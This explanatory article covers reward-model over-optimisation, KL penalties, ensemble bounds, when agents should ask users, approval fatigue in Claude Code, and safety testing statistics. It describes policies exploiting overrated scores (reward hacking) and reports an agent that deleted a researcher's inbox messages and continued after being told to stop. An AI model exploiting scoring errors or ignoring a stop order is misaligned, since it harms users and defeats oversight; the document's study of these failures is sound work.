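Suppose a car's planner generates several candidate trajectories at a crosswalk and drives the one with the highest score. For ordinary trajectories, the scores are correct and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But one candidate in 1,000 passes close to a pedestrian in a way that no passenger has judged. The model scores it 5, although its true utility is −20.

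| Candidates | Chance that at least one is overrated | Average score of the choice | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −11.5 |

A wider search helps at first and then does great harm, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Comparing the model with passengers' answers on a few hundred typical trajectories would probably not reveal the fault.

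Small random errors do less damage. If the errors and the true utilities are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, half of any gain in score is real on average. For example, a trajectory that scores 3 above the mean has a true utility about 1.5 above it. A higher score still means a better trajectory on average, so errors of this kind can't explain a decline.

### How far optimisation can go

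Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. They used a large reward model in place of people so that they would know the right answers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

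They measured how far a policy π had moved from the original policy π₀ by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the two behave identically:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right].$$

With *D* as the square root of this divergence, the true score followed one formula when a program picked the best of *n* answers and another after reinforcement learning:

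$$R_{\text{best of }n}=D(\alpha-\beta D),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=D(\alpha-\beta\ln D).$$

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score under best-of-*n* selection peaks at a *D* of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. At a *D* of 5, the gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

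More comparisons raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. That threshold applies to neural networks that judge text, but a model with four driving features can learn from far fewer comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gain. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, no method can improve the average reward by more than

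$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. If *p* is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. The divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A policy that moves further from known behaviour than its data support gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

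In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model took the place of people, and smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of ln *M*, even when a third of the labels were wrong. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish sharply with more data. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and left tests with human preferences to future work.

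### Staying close to known behaviour

A common defence is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a policy whose behaviour engineers already know:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(\tau)]-\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi_0).$$

The best policy then multiplies each trajectory's probability under the known policy by *e*<sup>*u*(τ)/κ</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the known policy makes an ordinary stop, with a score of 1, on 99.9% of approaches and the overrated close pass, with a score of 5, on the rest. The new policy makes the close pass 0.7% of the time with κ at 2, 5% with κ at 1, and 75% with κ at 0.5. It never makes the close pass if the known policy never does.

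Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the true score was no better than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence also measures how much behaviour changes, regardless of how much harm the change does. Making the close pass ten times as common, from 0.1% to 1% of approaches, adds a divergence of only 0.014. If the known policy was copied from a driver who rolls past stop signs, a penalty for deviating from it helps preserve the habit.

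### Marking down uncertain scores

Engineers can also train several preference models on different samples of the answers and distrust the scores on which they disagree. The policy then maximises a *lower confidence bound*,

$$u_{\text{low}}(\tau)=\hat u(\tau)-\lambda\hat\sigma(\tau),$$

where *û* is the average of the models' scores, σ̂ is their standard deviation and λ sets the caution. For a cost, the engineer adds the margin instead of subtracting it.

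| Trajectory | Scores from five models | Average | Standard deviation | Lower bound (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 1.9 |
| Close pass | −3, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

The close pass scores higher on average, but the early stop has the higher lower bound. Aouad and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the data cover the relevant behaviour. They also cite experiments with groups of reward models. According to the title of one of these papers, by Eisenstein and colleagues, such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

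The method relies on the models making different mistakes. If a parked van hid the pedestrian from everyone who judged the clips, all five models will probably overrate the close pass by a similar amount. The standard deviation across the models will then be small, so the lower bound will barely reduce the score.

### Fresh labels on the new behaviour

Neither of these defences measures whether people like what the new policy does. To find out, the engineer needs people to judge the new policy's own runs. If the planner starts to choose close passes, a few labels on those runs will correct the score where it matters most, whereas another thousand comparisons of ordinary stops might not change it.

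In the robot tests by Li and colleagues, small batches of such labels brought the true cost from above the limit to below it on both Goal and Push. On Push, it fell from 37.48 to 34.86, against a limit of 35. The labels also lowered the return by 6% on Goal and 15% on Push. They were generated by a script that made no errors.

Users can give fresh labels only after the policy has produced the behaviour. A car's policy should do this in a simulator. A software agent that works on a user's real files can also ask before it acts.

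### When to interrupt

Let *q* be the probability that the user would object to an action, *L* the loss if the agent takes an action she objects to, and *c* the cost of interrupting her with a question. Acting without asking has an expected loss of *qL*. If she always answers correctly, asking costs only *c*. The agent should therefore ask if

$$qL>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{c}{L}.$$

If acting against the user's wishes carries a loss of 200 and asking her carries a loss of 1, the agent should ask whenever the chance that she would object is above 0.5%. If it asked only when an objection was more likely than not, it would accept an expected loss of up to 100 to avoid a loss of 1.

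Sometimes the agent should skip the action. If a wanted action is worth *b* to her, skipping it has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*b*. With *b* at 10, skipping is better than asking once *q* is above 90%, because she would almost certainly say no. So the agent should act when *q* is below 0.5%, ask when it is between 0.5% and 90%, and skip the action when it is above 90%.

The table applies the rule to an agent that edits files, sends messages and spends money. The figures are invented, and each question takes a dollar's worth of the user's time.

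| Action | Chance of objection | Loss | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | 5% | $2 | $0.10 | Act |
| Delete a file that has no backup | 1% | $200 | $2 | Ask |
| Send a routine reply to a colleague | 2% | $20 | $0.40 | Act |
| Send the same message to every customer | 2% | $2,000 | $40 | Ask |
| Renew a $12 subscription | 1% | $12 | $0.12 | Act |
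| Buy a $400 ticket that is not refundable | 1% | $400 | $4 | Ask |

The user is most likely to object to the edit, but the system doesn't need to ask about it because she can reverse it in seconds. Making an action reversible can therefore prevent more interruptions than predicting her wishes more accurately. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that practitioners care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened.

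The rule can miss a risk that builds up if the agent applies it to one action at a time. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 0.4% chance of an objection and a loss of 200. Each step has an expected loss of 0.8, so the agent never asks. Yet the whole plan has an expected loss of 80 and, if the steps are independent, a 33% chance of at least one objection. Asking one question about the whole plan would be well worth it, even if the user needed ten times as long to answer.

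The rule also assumes that the agent respects the answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a case where this assumption failed. A safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when told to stop.

### Predicting what a user would permit

An agent needs an estimate of *q* to use the rule. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether people would let an agent share particular data with particular tools. They recruited 205 people in the United States and gave each a series of imaginary requests, such as booking a flight. For each item of data, participants could always share it, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it.

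The prediction program gave a language model the person's earlier decisions and facts about her, such as her age and trust in AI. It added predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The program correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. For the quarter of decisions on which it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time.

Participants had allowed sharing in 69% of these decisions, so a program that always predicted yes would have been right that often. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the program did slightly worse, at 66.9%. With decisions from one to four earlier requests, it reached 77.7%. Its accuracy varied between people, averaging 97.6% for the fifth of participants it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst.

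Even 85.1% is too low for an agent to act on its own when much is at stake. Of the requests that the program would have granted, users had refused 7.2%. At that rate, the agent should act without asking only if the harm from a wrongly granted request is less than about 14 times the burden of asking. The program would also have granted 15.2% of all the requests that users refused.

The test also left out the hardest cases. It used only "always" and "never" answers, although more than half of participants' answers were one-time answers, which in this study meant that they wanted the agent to ask again. Participants disagreed most about sensitive data. They split almost evenly between sharing and refusing to share account passwords and similar credentials, so other people's choices do little to predict what a new user would want.

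Predicting someone's decision correctly doesn't make it a good decision. Almost all participants (97%) shared data that the task didn't require at least once. When participants mistakenly thought the task required such data, they shared it 78% of the time. A program that predicted these answers perfectly and acted on them would share the data too. Wu and colleagues suggest keeping users involved in some decisions and requiring more confidence in sensitive areas.

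### Does approval mean acceptance?

Developers of software agents have a much larger record of permission decisions than any survey, because their products routinely ask users for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this programming agent approve 97% of requests for individual actions. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A preference model trained on these approvals would predict that users accept nearly everything the agent does.

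Most of the requests were probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests they read plans more carefully than single commands.

Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request during a programming session. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

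The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated reviewer. In the earlier post, that reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

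A low rejection rate has at least two explanations. If *h* is the share of requests that users actually read, and they approve all the others, then

$$\text{rejection rate}=h\times\text{share they would object to}.$$

A rejection rate of 3% could mean that users read every request and object to 3% of them, or that they read only 13.6% and object to 22% of those. An agent can't tell which is true from the approvals alone, but the difference can change whether it should ask. If taking an action the user objects to has a loss of 20 and asking has a loss of 1, the agent should act when the chance of an objection is 3% and ask when it is 22%.

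Inattention also makes asking less useful. If the user notices an objectionable action only with probability *h*, a question prevents an expected loss of *hqL*, and the threshold becomes

$$q>\frac{c}{hL}.$$

For a loss of 200 and a cost of 1, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 3.7% if *h* is 13.6%, and to 10% if *h* is 5%. A higher threshold doesn't make the actions the agent takes without asking any safer. At a 3% chance of an objection, each has an expected loss of 6, so the agent needs some other protection, such as a backup or an automatic block.

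Users also cannot judge some requests from what they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

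### Rules set in advance

If people stop reading repeated questions, it might help to let them decide once. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions over a day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. Another had an automated reviewer that let some actions through and referred the rest. A third group set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

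| | Every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of questions about excessive actions answered yes | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules got the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they usually said yes. They saw fewer questions than the people who judged every action, so tiredness alone doesn't explain their higher approval rate. Part of the difference may be that anyone who had chosen "never" wasn't asked. Some of the third group also joined after random assignment had ended.

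Participants in this study may still have meant some of their approvals. Between 84% and 100% of those who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which goes beyond the task but does little harm. The agent will be too timid if an engineer counts every such approval as a mistake, and too bold if every approval counts as consent.

Undoing an action, stopping the agent halfway or rejecting a plan is better evidence of what users accept than an approval is, because each takes some attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Developers can also add a few harmless test requests that any attentive user would refuse, and give less weight to approvals from sessions in which the user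 approved them.

### Three different test results

Suppose a carmaker's preference model correctly predicts 95% of the comparisons that engineers held back from training. The trained car breaks a safety rule on 30 of 10,000 simulated approaches, and after twenty approaches each, 48 of 50 passengers say they would ride again. These three tests measure different things, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

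Agreement on held-back comparisons shows how well the model predicts answers about the kind of clips in the dataset. It doesn't test the model on policy behavior missing from those clips. In the Button task that Li and colleagues used, only the policy based on the more accurate of two cost models broke the limit.

The violation rate measures how often the policy's behaviour breaks a standard that doesn't depend on the learned model. In the example it is 0.3%. It doesn't measure whether people like the car, because a car that stops 30 m from every crosswalk might have no violations even if nobody wants to ride in it.

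Passengers' verdicts after use do show this, including how hard the braking felt, which a video clip can't convey. But if 0.3% of approaches involve a violation, a passenger has a 94% chance of seeing none in twenty approaches. Even people who see the agent's actions may misjudge how well they are protected. The group with its own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, but Yan found no reliable difference between it and either of the other groups in how much control participants felt they had.

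### Zero violations in 300 runs

A violation rate measured on a limited number of runs is itself uncertain. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. The system may be far safer than that, but 300 runs are too few to show it. Lowering the bound to one violation in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a violation.

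The runs also have to be independent. If the car drives 30 routes ten times each and does the same thing every time on a given route, the engineer has tested only 30 cases, not 300, and the bound is 9.5%. The runs must also resemble real use, since 300 runs on dry roads don't show how the car handles ice.

Repeated attempts weaken the test further. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. If a developer tests 20 such policies, each on new runs, and releases the first that passes, the chance that at least one will pass by luck is 63%. A developer who plans several attempts needs a stricter bound for each.

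### Building the test into training

High-confidence safe RLHF, which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds a statistical guarantee into training. Lin and Brown group it with Safe RLHF, which adjusts a multiplier until the estimated average cost is within the limit. A high-confidence method must also allow for the error in that estimate.

The general idea is to divide the data in two. The program trains a candidate policy with one part and uses the other only to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's average cost. It releases the policy if the bound is within the limit and otherwise keeps the old one. For costs between 0 and *m*, a simple 95% bound on the true average is

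$$\bar C+m\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

where *C̄* is the average cost in *n* independent test runs.

Suppose the limit is 0.10 and no run can have a cost above 1. With 300 test runs, the margin is 0.071, so the candidate passes only if its measured average is below 0.029. With 3,000 runs, the margin shrinks to 0.022 and an average of 0.077 passes. A candidate trained to meet the limit exactly would nearly always fail, so the program has to train it to a stricter limit. The policy must therefore be more cautious when there is little test data, which is sensible for a system that has barely been tested.

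Rare disasters greatly increase the number of test runs needed. If a collision has a cost of 30, the same formula requires about 135,000 runs to pass a limit of 0.10, even if the measured cost is zero. More refined bounds need fewer runs when costs vary little, but no formula can rule out a rare collision when there are too few runs to reveal it.

If the costs come from a learned model, the guarantee also applies only to the model's cost estimates. Suppose the model gives a near miss a cost of 0.05 because the people who labelled the clips couldn't see the pedestrian. A policy with a near miss on every approach would then have an average cost of 0.05 and pass the test with 3,000 runs. An engineer can find this mistake only by checking some of the runs against a record of what happened.
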